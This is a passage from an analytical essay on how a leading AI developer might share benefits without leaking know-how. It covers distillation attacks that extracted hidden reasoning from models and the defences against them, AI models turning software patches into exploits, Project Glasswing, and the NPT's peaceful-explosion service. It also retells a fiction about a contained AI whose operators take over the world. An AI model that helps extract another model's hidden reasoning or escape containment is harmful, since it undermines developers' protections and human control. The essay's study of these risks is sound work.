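OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes another campaign, which began in the first week of July 2026 and aimed to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI found that the operators had obtained reasoning by manipulating their own interactions with the models, without accessing a database or reading other users' stored conversations. It linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

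By autumn both companies were reporting much stronger defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. A campaign of 16 million exchanges that lost 99 per cent of them would still have 160,000, more than six times the largest collection in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But a competitive model needs far more data than their small student models did, so the cut may hurt a serious rival more than this comparison suggests. Anthropic's estimate also depends on how much harvesting it can detect.

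OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier requests succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, some with exact traces and others with high-level summaries. After distillation and a small amount of reinforcement learning, the students with exact traces did better. Javaheri and colleagues found almost no gap after reinforcement learning, but they expanded the summaries into full traces before training on them, studied mathematics, and may have used more reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also found that unexpanded summaries were poor training material and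 that traces rebuilt from them were much better. OpenAI's result is therefore a good reason to protect exact traces, but weaker evidence that summaries are safe to show, because a determined rival would try to expand them first.

Refusing to answer is a blunter defence. It leaves a student model no reply from the teacher model to learn from, but it also denies answers to honest customers with the same question. Javaheri and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions stopped a rival developer from using the model to improve its own in that field.

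### What a person learns from an explanation

Suppose someone asks an AI which two numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to 8,051. The answer is 83 and 97. Anyone can check this by multiplying, but it doesn't help them factor another number. An explanation would show that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always splits into two factors, here (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A reader who follows this can factor 9,991 in her head, because it is 100² − 3², or 97 × 103.

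An answer reveals the content of a result, while an explanation also teaches the method behind it. Someone who masters enough methods also gains some general ability. A reader needs only one good explanation to learn a method, where a student model may need thousands, and she can pass it on to colleagues. Limiting the number of replies per account therefore does much less to stop people learning than to stop distillation.

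Answers sometimes reveal the method as well, at least to an expert. If the AI tells a town to fit a filter containing iron oxide, the mayor learns only what to buy, but a water chemist may guess that the pollutant is arsenic and use the same filter elsewhere.

An explanation also differs from a reasoning trace, which is a model's working, including its false starts. An explanation is written for a reader and can leave out how the AI came up with the idea. The explanation above doesn't mention what made squares worth trying, so a leader could publish it and keep some of its skill at discovery to itself. People generally learn more easily from a clean explanation than from rough working, and the same may be true of models. Llama scored 62.0 per cent with traces rebuilt from R1's answers alone, against 59.6 per cent with R1's real ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute such cases to the dead ends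 in real traces, which rebuilt ones mostly lack. A leader that hides its AI's traces but lets the AI answer "why?" therefore protects little of the method from an attentive customer.

### Whether every answer belongs to the same form

The AI can reply to the same question from the town with polluted water by confirming that a well is unsafe, recommending a filter, or explaining the chemistry in full, from the first measurement to the final choice. If the leader counted all three as "answers", it would apply one rule to outputs that leak very different amounts of knowledge.

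A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so 16 million of them reveal at most two megabytes, about the size of a photograph. If each answer came with a derivation as long as R1's reasoning traces, the derivations would total almost 100 billion tokens.

Short answers can still reveal a lot if the rival chooses the questions. A rival with a list of 1,000 ways to make a filter could identify the right one with ten yes-or-no questions, if the AI would answer whatever it was asked, because ten such answers can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities. A rival can also use an AI's judgements to train its own model. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which provides the signal that reinforcement learning needs. In this kind of training, the rival's model does the reasoning itself and needs only a grade for the result.

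A single recommendation reveals which option the AI preferred in one case. A rival with thousands of recommendations, and the facts of each case, can train a model to make similar choices without knowing the AI's reasons. Researchers first studied this kind of copying on image classifiers, which output little more than a label.

It therefore makes sense to treat derivations separately from verdicts and recommendations. For verdicts and recommendations, which are shorter, the leader also has to consider how many replies one party can collect and who chooses the questions. A published list of unsafe wells is close to a finished outcome because residents can act on it and nobody can use it to probe the AI. An open service that answers any yes-or-no question gives equally short replies, but it is not close to a finished outcome because users can probe the AI by choosing what to ask.

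This leaves out cases in which the customer wants the derivation itself. A mathematician who asks for a proof has little use for the bare word "true". Under a strict outcomes-only model, the leader would have to turn her away or give her a verdict to take on trust. Javaheri and colleagues point out, in discussing distillation, that a researcher and a rival may both ask for the steps of a proof, and that leaving some out harms both.

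### What hiding explanations costs honest users

Some of the costs fall directly on customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's new defences at under 0.1 per cent, but adds that the company may charge for a legitimate request it blocks, even though the customer gets no reply. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a service handling 10 million honest requests a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.

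Other users get a reply they can't follow. Allouah and colleagues had a model score traces from 1 to 5 according to whether a reader could identify and check each step. A human rater who scored 30 of the traces without knowing their origin broadly agreed with the model. Antidistillation sampling produced fewer high-scoring traces than the group's own gentler defence, which steers the teacher towards wording that a weaker model would also be likely to produce. The two defences protected the teacher about equally well against the student that adapted, so a developer that chose antidistillation sampling would have made its traces harder to check without protecting the teacher much better.

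O'Shei is concerned about people who leave AI agents to work unsupervised. He concedes that visible reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Without it, a faulty process runs longer before anyone notices, and the customer may find out only after the agent has deleted something. Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning tokens. His objection applies more to reasoning traces than to explanations given afterward, which come too late to stop an agent.

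If an AI gives a town's engineer only a recommendation, she can't tell when it doesn't fit, for instance because the AI has assumed that the water is more acidic than it is. If the AI had also explained its reasoning, she could have seen that assumption and corrected it with a cheap test.

Javaheri and colleagues expect competition to limit these drawbacks, because users would prefer a less protected model to one that is harder to use. That may well be true while several companies sell models of similar quality, but a company whose AI is far ahead has less to fear, since customers who switch to a less protected model would get worse answers.

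## Software and physical goods

A customer who buys a program or a filter can study it for years without the leader knowing. The leader can't apply the controls of hosted access to something it has already sold, so it must decide before the sale how much it will let a buyer learn.

### Hosted programs, compiled programs and source code

The leader could supply the program that runs the town's treatment plant in three ways:

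| Supplied as | What the town receives | What a curious person can learn | The leader's control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted program | Only the results, over a network | How the program behaves on the inputs they try | Can log, limit, repair or withdraw it |
| Compiled program | Instructions for a processor | Its behaviour on any number of inputs and, with effort, its procedure | Almost none |
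| Source code | The text that programmers read and edit | The procedure, with names and comments that explain it | Almost none |

Suppose the program adds 3 per cent more of a chemical for every degree the water is below 10 °C. In the source code, the measured temperature has a name such as "water temperature", and a comment explains that the reaction slows down in the cold. A compiler, the tool that translates source code into processor instructions, discards the comment and usually the name. It keeps the 10 and the 3 per cent because the processor needs them. An expert who finds that part of the compiled program can copy the rule exactly, but has to work out what it is for.

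If the program stays on the leader's computers, the town's engineer can still send it made-up readings and watch how the dose changes. Working out how the program sets the dose this way is easy when it uses one rule, and much harder when hundreds of readings affect each other.

Decompilation recovers readable source code from a compiled program. The survey *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) says that success is commonly judged by whether an ordinary compiler accepts the recovered code without manual repair. Code can pass this test and still do the wrong thing, so *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) also requires the recovered code to behave like the original. According to the paper, most methods that use language models still attempt the whole translation in one pass. It proposes giving the model information about errors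 so that it can correct them over several rounds, as a human analyst would.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well AI can copy a program that it can run but not read. The AI is in roughly the same position as someone using a hosted program, except that no owner is watching or charging for each request.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could recreate 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, given only each compiled program and its documentation. The models had to write programs that behaved the same way as the originals, without reading the compiled instructions or using the internet, and hidden tests compared the two. None of the nine models passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on 3 per cent of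 the programs.

Results were very different on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the AI evaluator METR. Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and failed only one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* put the model's overall score at 56 per cent. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted the researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent.

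Spending explains part of the difference. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, while one of the largest MirrorCode attempts cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days. According to Epoch AI, the models in MirrorCode could also check their work against about two thirds of the tests, whereas those in ProgramBench saw none. A rival copying a real product would have to write its own tests, but could afford far more than $4.

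Spending more money improves results on ProgramBench. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in which a lead agent divided the work among several others. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and they improved most on the easy programs. The extra agents helped most before coding began, when they tried out the original program to learn what it did. Cheap models could do much of this exploring. A strong lead with cheap explorers achieved almost half the improvement of a team made up entirely of strong models, for about 14 per cent of the added cost. The owner of a hosted program can make exploration slow and expensive by limiting requests, but those limits don't apply to someone who has their own copy.

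These benchmarks probably exaggerate how well AI would copy an unfamiliar program, because the models may have seen the originals' public source code in training. But memorisation doesn't fully explain the results, since Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had. *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* describes a newer OpenAI evaluation in which models built SQLite from scratch in less common languages. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 87.4 per cent of the tests (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra*). Memorisation may matter more here, because SQLite is among the most widely used programs in the world and its code has been public for decades.

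None of these experiments measures *L*, the share of a rival's time that an output saves. To measure it, someone would have to time an AI writing the bioinformatics toolkit with the original at hand, and compare that with the time it takes from a general description of the problem.

A copy made by observing a program's behaviour may also lack the most valuable part of the original. Yang and colleagues found that the models tended to put everything in one large file, organised quite differently from human-written code. Their tests accept any method that produces the right output. Suppose the leading AI discovers a much faster way of planning delivery routes. A rival that sees only the routes might write a program that finds equally good ones but takes a thousand times longer. A compiled copy of the leader's program contains the fast method, and a patient expert or an AI can look for it there.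 A leader that wants to protect an algorithm therefore has a strong reason to host the program rather than distribute it.

If the leader hands over the source code, the rival can use it. Rewriting it in another language, perhaps to disguise where it came from, takes more work. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark for rewriting working programs in new languages, the best model scored about 70 per cent and cost $46 per test.

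### Repairs that reveal the flaw

A security patch is a hard case for a leader that wants to share only results, because the repair shows where the flaw was. Suppose the treatment program misbehaves when a sensor sends a negative number, and the leader supplies a new version that rejects negative numbers. Anyone with both versions can compare them, find the added check, and infer that negative numbers are dangerous to every plant still running the old version.

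Researchers recognised the danger long before language models. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues took patches for five Microsoft programs and automatically produced attacks on the unpatched versions. They warned that releasing patches gradually helps attackers who receive them early. In practice, turning a patch into an attack remained slow work for specialists. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis took attackers a month or more to exploit.

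Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how fast the company's models could turn software patches into working attacks. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, 18 patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model produced its first working attack in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Because Mozilla, the browser's developer, publishes repairs in its public source code before it sends them to users, the first attack was ready 18 days before users could install the corrected version.

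Windows is a harder target because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The model received the compiled files from before and after 21 patches, the output of standard analysis tools and Microsoft's public notices. It again produced eight working attacks, for about $2,000 each. The two results aren't a clean comparison of public and secret source code, since the flaws and the kinds of attack differed. But withholding the source code clearly didn't stop the patches from revealing enough to build attacks. Even a fairly fast system for updating office computers takes a week to offer a Windows patch to 90 per cent of them.

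The Firefox tests ran outside the full browser, and a real attacker must also find victims, reach their machines and avoid detection. But few people used to have the skills for the step that Xiao and colleagues measured, which made it the slowest.

Hosting the treatment program on the leader's computers would avoid this problem, because the leader could repair it there without giving anyone a patch to study. Each repair to delivered software protects users who install it quickly but endangers the rest. Xiao and colleagues are most concerned about industrial control systems and medical devices, whose owners can often install updates only at fixed times. The town's treatment plant would use such a control system.

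Withholding the repair is becoming less useful too, because others may find the flaw without it. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company will keep serious flaws reported from January 2027 secret for up to 30 days, down from 90, while the software's developers fix them. Anthropic explains that the 90-day limit made sense when it could expect a flaw to stay private for months, but if one model can find a flaw, another is now increasingly likely to find it too. In terms of leakage, *T*₀ is shrinking. If a rival's AI would have found the flaw within a week anyway, the patch saves the rival only a few days.

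### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced both problems in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company considered it too dangerous to release because attackers could use it as easily as defenders. Under the compromise set out in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Everyone else would get the repaired software but not the model.

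For the public, this was close to sharing only outcomes. Someone who updates their browser gets a safer one but learns nothing about the AI that found the flaws. The partners received much more, because their staff could query the model themselves. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, subject to its security requirements. In October it opened its strongest models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of access.

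The model found flaws far faster than people could fix them. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 per cent.

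*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compares 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger with 217 marked as fixed. That ratio is too harsh a measure of the repairs, because most of the findings had not reached a maintainer who could fix them and Anthropic's own count of patches is almost three times higher than the ledger's. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the public figures leave out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair quietly in their own products. Those repairs may be substantial. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

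VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which was the purpose of the project. VulnCheck's count of findings marked as duplicates is more informative. It rose from 2 on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. Some of that increase may be delayed bookkeeping, but it fits Anthropic's claim that different people and models increasingly find the same flaws.

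A newer service withholds more from its recipients. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes OSS Scanner, in which Anthropic runs the scans and the projects receive only the findings. The maintainers can't question the model, and nobody at Anthropic reviews the findings before they arrive. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of their 34 published reports from the service as not being security flaws, confirmed 6 as minor and had yet to assess the other 9. Checking the reports took the maintainers time, and they could not have done it if the leader had sent only a verdict without supporting details. The leader also could not keep an open-source repair secret, because the project publishes every change.

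Anthropic never expected the restriction to work for long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The project used the lead to repair as much as possible before then.

### Hidden functions and the Omega Team

Besides giving away knowledge, a program can do something that its recipient, or even its supplier, doesn't know about. The physicist Max Tegmark describes both dangers in a story from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), reprinted in *Nautilus* as "The Last Invention of Man."

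In the story, a secret group called the Omega Team has built Prometheus, an AI that can improve itself. To raise money, the team considers selling computer games, which Prometheus could design in a day and which might bring in $250 million in a week. A security specialist on the team objects because the Omegas can't fully understand a complicated program written by Prometheus, so they can't rule out that it would spread across the internet from customers' computers. She also worries that a skilled user might analyse a game, discover the software cage the team built to contain Prometheus's programs, and decide to investigate. The team gives up games and most other software and sells animated films instead.

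The specialist's two objections call for opposite remedies. Making the program hard to read would protect the leader's knowledge, but it would also make it hard for the customer or an independent inspector to find a hidden function. Publishing the source code would make hidden functions easier to find, but it would give rivals the method. If the leader hosts the program itself, it protects both its knowledge and the customer's computer. The customer must then trust the leader with its data, however, and bad instructions from a hosted program can still harm a plant that follows them.

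Even if the AI adds no hidden functions, a leader could deliberately add one, for example to switch off a rival state's treatment plants in a crisis. A buyer can't tell from the outside whether a product has one, and testing a product is hard when its design is secret.

The films were a safer choice because a film is data that a player displays, not a program with access to the customer's machine. But customers could see everything in the films and still not know their purpose. Later in the story, the Omegas use their media company to change people's political views and eventually take over the world.

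Companies that the Omegas secretly control also sell better batteries, solar panels and drugs, and patent many of the inventions. But the Omegas keep their improved computer hardware to themselves and use it only to upgrade Prometheus. This distinction makes sense outside fiction too, because a rival that bought faster chips could use them to train a better AI without learning how they worked. A leader must therefore consider how rivals could benefit from using a product, as well as from copying it.

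### Why a product hides how it was made

As with the pill described earlier, the design of most physical goods is easier to discover than the manufacturing process. An engineer can take a ceramic filter apart, measure its pores and identify its materials. But the finished filter may hold few clues to the temperature of the kiln, the order in which workers added the ingredients, or how many filters cracked before the factory got the process right. A maker needs all of this to produce a million good filters at a reasonable price.

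In 2021, for example, scientists at Stanford University recovered the genetic sequences of the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines from drops left in used vials and published them, so anyone could read the central part of the design. Moderna had also promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing know-how with Afrigen, a South African company that wanted to make a similar vaccine. Afrigen still produced one at laboratory scale by early 2022, as Maxmen reported in *South African scientists copy Moderna's COVID vaccine*. By then Moderna was supplying hundreds of millions of doses a year. Afrigen didn't have to design the vaccine because it knew the sequence, but it still had most of the work of building a factory and running trials ahead of it.

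*Imitation Costs and Patents* by Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) is the best-known measurement of imitation. It uses data from American companies on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery to compare the cost of developing and introducing an imitation with the cost of the original. These costs include everything from research to factory equipment and the start of production.

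On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. In the terms used earlier, *L* was about 0.35 for cost and 0.3 for time. But the cost ratio was below 0.4 or above 0.9 in about half of the cases, and in about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield and colleagues attributed those cases largely to know-how that the innovator had built up and not disclosed in its patents. Patents typically added only 11 per cent to the cost of imitation, but about 30 per cent for drugs. Competitors imitated about 60 per cent of the patented products within four years.

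These values of *L* are approximate. They compare the imitator with the innovator rather than with the same imitator working alone, and a less skilled company would have needed longer than the innovator did. Imitators could also learn from sources other than the product, such as suppliers and former employees.

Companies' own opinions add to this picture. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) reported a 1994 survey of 1,478 industrial research laboratories in American manufacturing. Managers estimated for what share of their innovations each form of protection had been effective. The averages, in per cent, were:

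| Form of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51 | 51 |
| Being first | 53 | 38 |
| Having the right factories and manufacturing skills | 46 | 43 |
| Having the right sales and service | 43 | 31 |
| Patents | 35 | 23 |

Secrecy protected products as well as it protected processes, according to the figures, though it should have protected products much less well if selling them always exposed their design. One likely reason, which Cohen and colleagues discuss, is that companies keep a product secret until its launch and then rely on patents or on having arrived first. They can keep a process secret for as long as they use it.

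### Rivals who have AI

Both surveys describe rivals whose engineers worked without AI, so a leader can't simply adopt the surveys' percentages. An invented example shows what might change. A rival wants to make the leader's new battery. Working alone, it would need 24 months of research and 16 months to build and adjust a factory, or 40 months in all. With a battery to take apart, research falls to 4 months and the total to 20.

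| What the rival's AI speeds up tenfold | Months alone (*T*₀) | Months with the battery (*T*₁) | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Both invention and copying | 18.4 | 16.4 | 0.11 |
| Only copying | 40 | 16.4 | 0.59 |

If AI speeds up invention as much as copying, selling the battery leaks less than before, because the rival could soon have invented it anyway and spends most of its time on the factory. If AI helps only with copying, selling the battery leaks more. The software experiments suggest that AI is especially good at copying, since it can compare each attempt with the original and try again within seconds. A leader far ahead would also expect to face a rival that depends on copying because its AI can't invent.

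Factories also change this calculation, because a battery maker needs machines, materials and reliable workers, while a software copy is ready to use once it passes its tests. AI may shorten the factory stage too, by planning experiments or predicting which settings will fail. The 16 months in the table are therefore an assumption, and nobody has repeated the survey by Mansfield and colleagues with companies that use current AI models.

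### A drug designed by a private AI

Suppose the leader's AI designs a pill against a common cancer, and the leader wants to sell it worldwide without revealing anything about the AI. The law forces it to reveal the molecule, but not how the AI found it:

1. **The patent.** Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. It must describe the molecule well enough for a skilled chemist to make and use it. It needn't explain how the inventor thought of it, and American law states that the way someone made an invention doesn't affect whether they can patent it.
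2. **The trials.** The leader has to test the drug in people and report the results. This takes years, however quickly the AI worked.
3. **The approval.** The American regulator, the FDA, receives a full account of the manufacturing process and keeps the trade secrets in it confidential. The official prescribing information, which anyone can read, includes the molecule's structure. In draft guidance of January 2025 on the use of AI in drug applications, the FDA expressly left out AI used to discover drugs.

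Skipping the patent would not keep the molecule secret, because the prescribing information would still reveal it. The leader might not be able to get a patent anyway if its AI did all the inventive work, since an American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor.

Copying the pill is now easier than the figures from Mansfield and colleagues suggest. Since 1984, an American generic drug maker has been able to rely on the original trials if it shows that its version delivers the same drug to the body in the same way. The main obstacle is the wait for patents and other exclusive rights to expire, which a rival state can avoid by ignoring foreign patents.

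The patent may also help rivals improve their own design systems. Drug patents often list dozens or hundreds of related molecules, with measurements of how well they work, and public databases such as BindingDB collect these measurements. One patent adds little to this data, but a leader that patented thousands of drugs would publish a large set of its AI's choices, which rivals could train on much as they train on a chatbot's replies.

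Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already keeps its design system, IsoDDE, private. In a February 2026 technical report, the company said IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as its predecessor, AlphaFold 3, on a hard test of predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. It also reported results for predicting how strongly molecules bind and for finding places on a protein where a drug could attach. It withheld the code, the trained parameters and the details of the model's design and training that another laboratory would need to rebuild the system.

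Isomorphic Labs' earlier openness about its methods helped others build comparable models. When Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they described the method at length but held back the code until November, and then released it only for non-commercial use. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, in September, and researchers at MIT followed with Boltz-1 in November. These teams already knew the field well, so the published description only partly explains their speed. Rivals of IsoDDE know what accuracy is possible and on which tests, but they have to find the method themselves.

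## Services performed by the technology's owner

When the leader performs a service directly, the recipient gets the result but no tool, design or instructions. The town with polluted water would get clean water, and the leader's people and machines would then leave. This looks like the closest of the four forms of help to a finished outcome, because it leaves the recipient nothing to take apart. Services often fit this definition less well in practice than in their contracts.

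Suppose the leader flies in a surgical robot to remove a patient's tumour, then flies it out again. Another surgeon can see from the scar where the robot cut, but not how it determined what to remove. For the patient, the operation is a benefit shared as a finished outcome. The hospital may also gain some knowledge, because its nurses stood beside the robot and its cameras may have recorded every movement of the instruments. If the robot stays for the next patient, the hospital also has a tool on site.

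Cleaning a river counts as a service if the leader pumps the water through machines on a barge and then takes the barge away. But if the leader releases a microbe that digests the pollutant, the leader has handed out a product, because anyone downstream can collect the microbe and breed it.

Network repair by an AI agent is the hardest case. Much of a network consists of settings and programs, so a repair usually leaves new settings or code on the client's machines. As with a software patch, the client can compare the versions before and after the repair to see what the agent changed. The repair comes closest to the definition when the agent only restarts a failed machine or restores lost data, but even then the client may be able to learn from its logs how the agent found the fault.

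### The promise of peaceful nuclear explosions

Governments once tried to share a dangerous technology in almost this way. In the 1960s, engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release gas trapped in rock. An explosive that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons from making or receiving nuclear explosives of any kind. In return, Article V promised those states the benefits of peaceful explosions.

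According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), the United States first raised the idea in 1966, during the treaty negotiations, that nuclear-weapon states could provide peaceful nuclear explosions to other countries as a service. Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat, took part in those negotiations. Under principles the United States set out in March 1967, the nuclear-weapon state would carry out the explosion itself and keep control of the device throughout. The draft treaties of 1965 and 1966 did not mention peaceful explosions. The August 1967 drafts promised their benefits only in the preamble, and Mexico led the effort to make that promise an obligation.

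In the final text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to hand over nuclear explosives, or control over them, to anyone. Article V requires the parties to make any benefits of peaceful explosions available without discrimination. The charge for the explosives must be as low as possible and exclude the cost of research and development. A country can obtain these benefits through an international body or by direct agreement with a supplier.

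The United States had already published a price guide in 1964. It listed a two-megaton nuclear explosive at $600,000, which covered materials, assembly and firing but not transport, safety studies or site preparation. By Shaker's figures, the same explosive power in TNT would have cost about $200 million.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons, worked out how to protect the secret. Its board approved the rules in June 1972, and the agency published them as IAEA's *Guidelines for the International Observation by the Agency of Nuclear Explosions* (1973). A project would have gone like this:

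1. The client, the supplier and the agency sign an agreement, normally at least 60 days before the explosive leaves the supplier's territory. It gives the purpose of the explosion, its approximate power, and the outside dimensions of the canister that holds the device.
2. The supplier lists every document and piece of equipment that could reveal the design.
3. Once the device leaves the supplier's territory or transport, the agency keeps it under surveillance 24 hours a day. Its observers may see the outside of the canister, but only the supplier's authorised citizens may look inside.
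4. After the explosion, the observers confirm that the device went off and that the explosion served its declared purpose.
5. If the supplier believes that the radioactive remains could reveal the design, the observers also make sure that nobody collects them.

The observers would have protected the supplier's secret from the client, which is unusual for inspectors. The fifth step addressed the risk that a service leaves a trace that reveals the method, as with the microbe in the river. Even under these rules, the client would have learned that an explosive of a certain power fits into a canister of a certain size, which is useful to someone designing a bomb.

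### What the scheme delivered

No country ever received an explosion under Article V. *A Review of IAEA Activities Relating to PNE*, by Delcoigne, a member of the agency's staff, describes how far the work had got by late 1975. The IAEA had procedures for handling requests and a register of states willing to supply explosions or advice. Madagascar had asked in 1971 whether a nuclear explosion could remove a rock obstructing a harbour project. France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all offered to send experts, but nothing further happened. Romania had asked about oil wells and Czechoslovakia about releasing gas.

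In June 1975 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency set up an advisory group on peaceful nuclear explosions. The group's tasks included comparing the cost of nuclear explosions with that of other methods, according to the United Nations' *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1975). Thirty-nine states attended the first meeting. The group last met in August 1977, after drawing up a list of principles and four possible forms for a legal agreement.

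Egypt came closest to requesting nuclear explosions. It was considering a channel to carry water from the Mediterranean down into the Qattara Depression, a low-lying area of desert, to generate electricity. According to IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995), agency experts visited in 1976, but Egypt didn't follow up with a request. In 1985 a conference of the treaty's members noted that nobody had demonstrated any benefits from such explosions.

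India had refused to join the treaty, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Eight months after the explosion, India presented its findings at an IAEA technical meeting. In 1975 the treaty's members responded by declaring that nuclear-weapon states could carry out explosions for non-members too, provided that this did not spread the ability to make the explosives.

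Shaker argues that if every country could get peaceful nuclear explosions on good terms, none would need to make its own, except to keep open the option of a weapon or to hide a military programme. India's 1974 test doesn't settle whether he was right, because no working service existed then. But during the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations, India and Brazil had already resisted giving up the right to make peaceful explosives, so the offer of a service had not satisfied them.

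Meanwhile, the technology was losing support. The budget of the American programme, Plowshare, fell from $13.7 million in 1970 to about $1 million in 1977, and the programme carried out no tests after 1973. Conventional methods had turned out to be better for economic, environmental and political reasons. Digging with nuclear explosions also conflicted with a 1963 treaty that forbids explosions that spread radioactive debris abroad. Monitoring stations in Canada detected radioactivity from a 35-kiloton digging test that the United States carried out in Nevada in December 1968.

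The Soviet Union continued peaceful nuclear explosions for longer. It reported using them to put out a gas-well fire, increase the flow of an oil field and create an underground store for gas, all on its own territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 ruled out peaceful explosions along with weapons tests for the states that accept it.

### The opposite promise in Article IV

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy other than explosions, such as power stations and medical isotopes. It recognises every member's right to develop them, and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". A country could therefore get a reactor, learn to run it, and perhaps build the next one itself, whereas under Article V it could get a harbour without learning about the nuclear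 explosive used to dig it. Guarantees of reactor fuel fall between these two arrangements.

Countries made much more use of Article IV. In 1978 the United Nations Development Programme alone spent almost $3 million on nuclear technical assistance, which the IAEA administered. The exchange of information was far from complete, and Shaker notes that commercial competition and industrial secrecy still limited it. But recipients built up their own skills.

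The Indian test shows the risk of this kind of sharing, although Canada supplied the reactor long before the treaty existed. To limit that risk, Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. The treaty relies on secrecy for explosives and on inspection for the related technologies that it allows countries to learn.

### Which of these problems would recur with AI

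Much of what went wrong was peculiar to nuclear explosions. An AI leader that cures patients or cleans rivers has no fallout to contain and no test ban to respect. Its clients would also have good reasons to accept the offer if the service was better than the alternatives, whereas the benefits that Article V promised to share did not yet exist and mostly never appeared.

One problem with the arrangement itself is that the client depends on the supplier's own interest in the technology. Once the United States had found better ways to dig and drill at home, it had little reason to maintain the programme for foreigners who would pay nothing towards research. Britain objected to an early draft of Article V because the draft might have obliged it to develop explosives that it neither wanted nor had the resources to produce. An AI leader might likewise lose interest in a disease that is rare in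 its own country.

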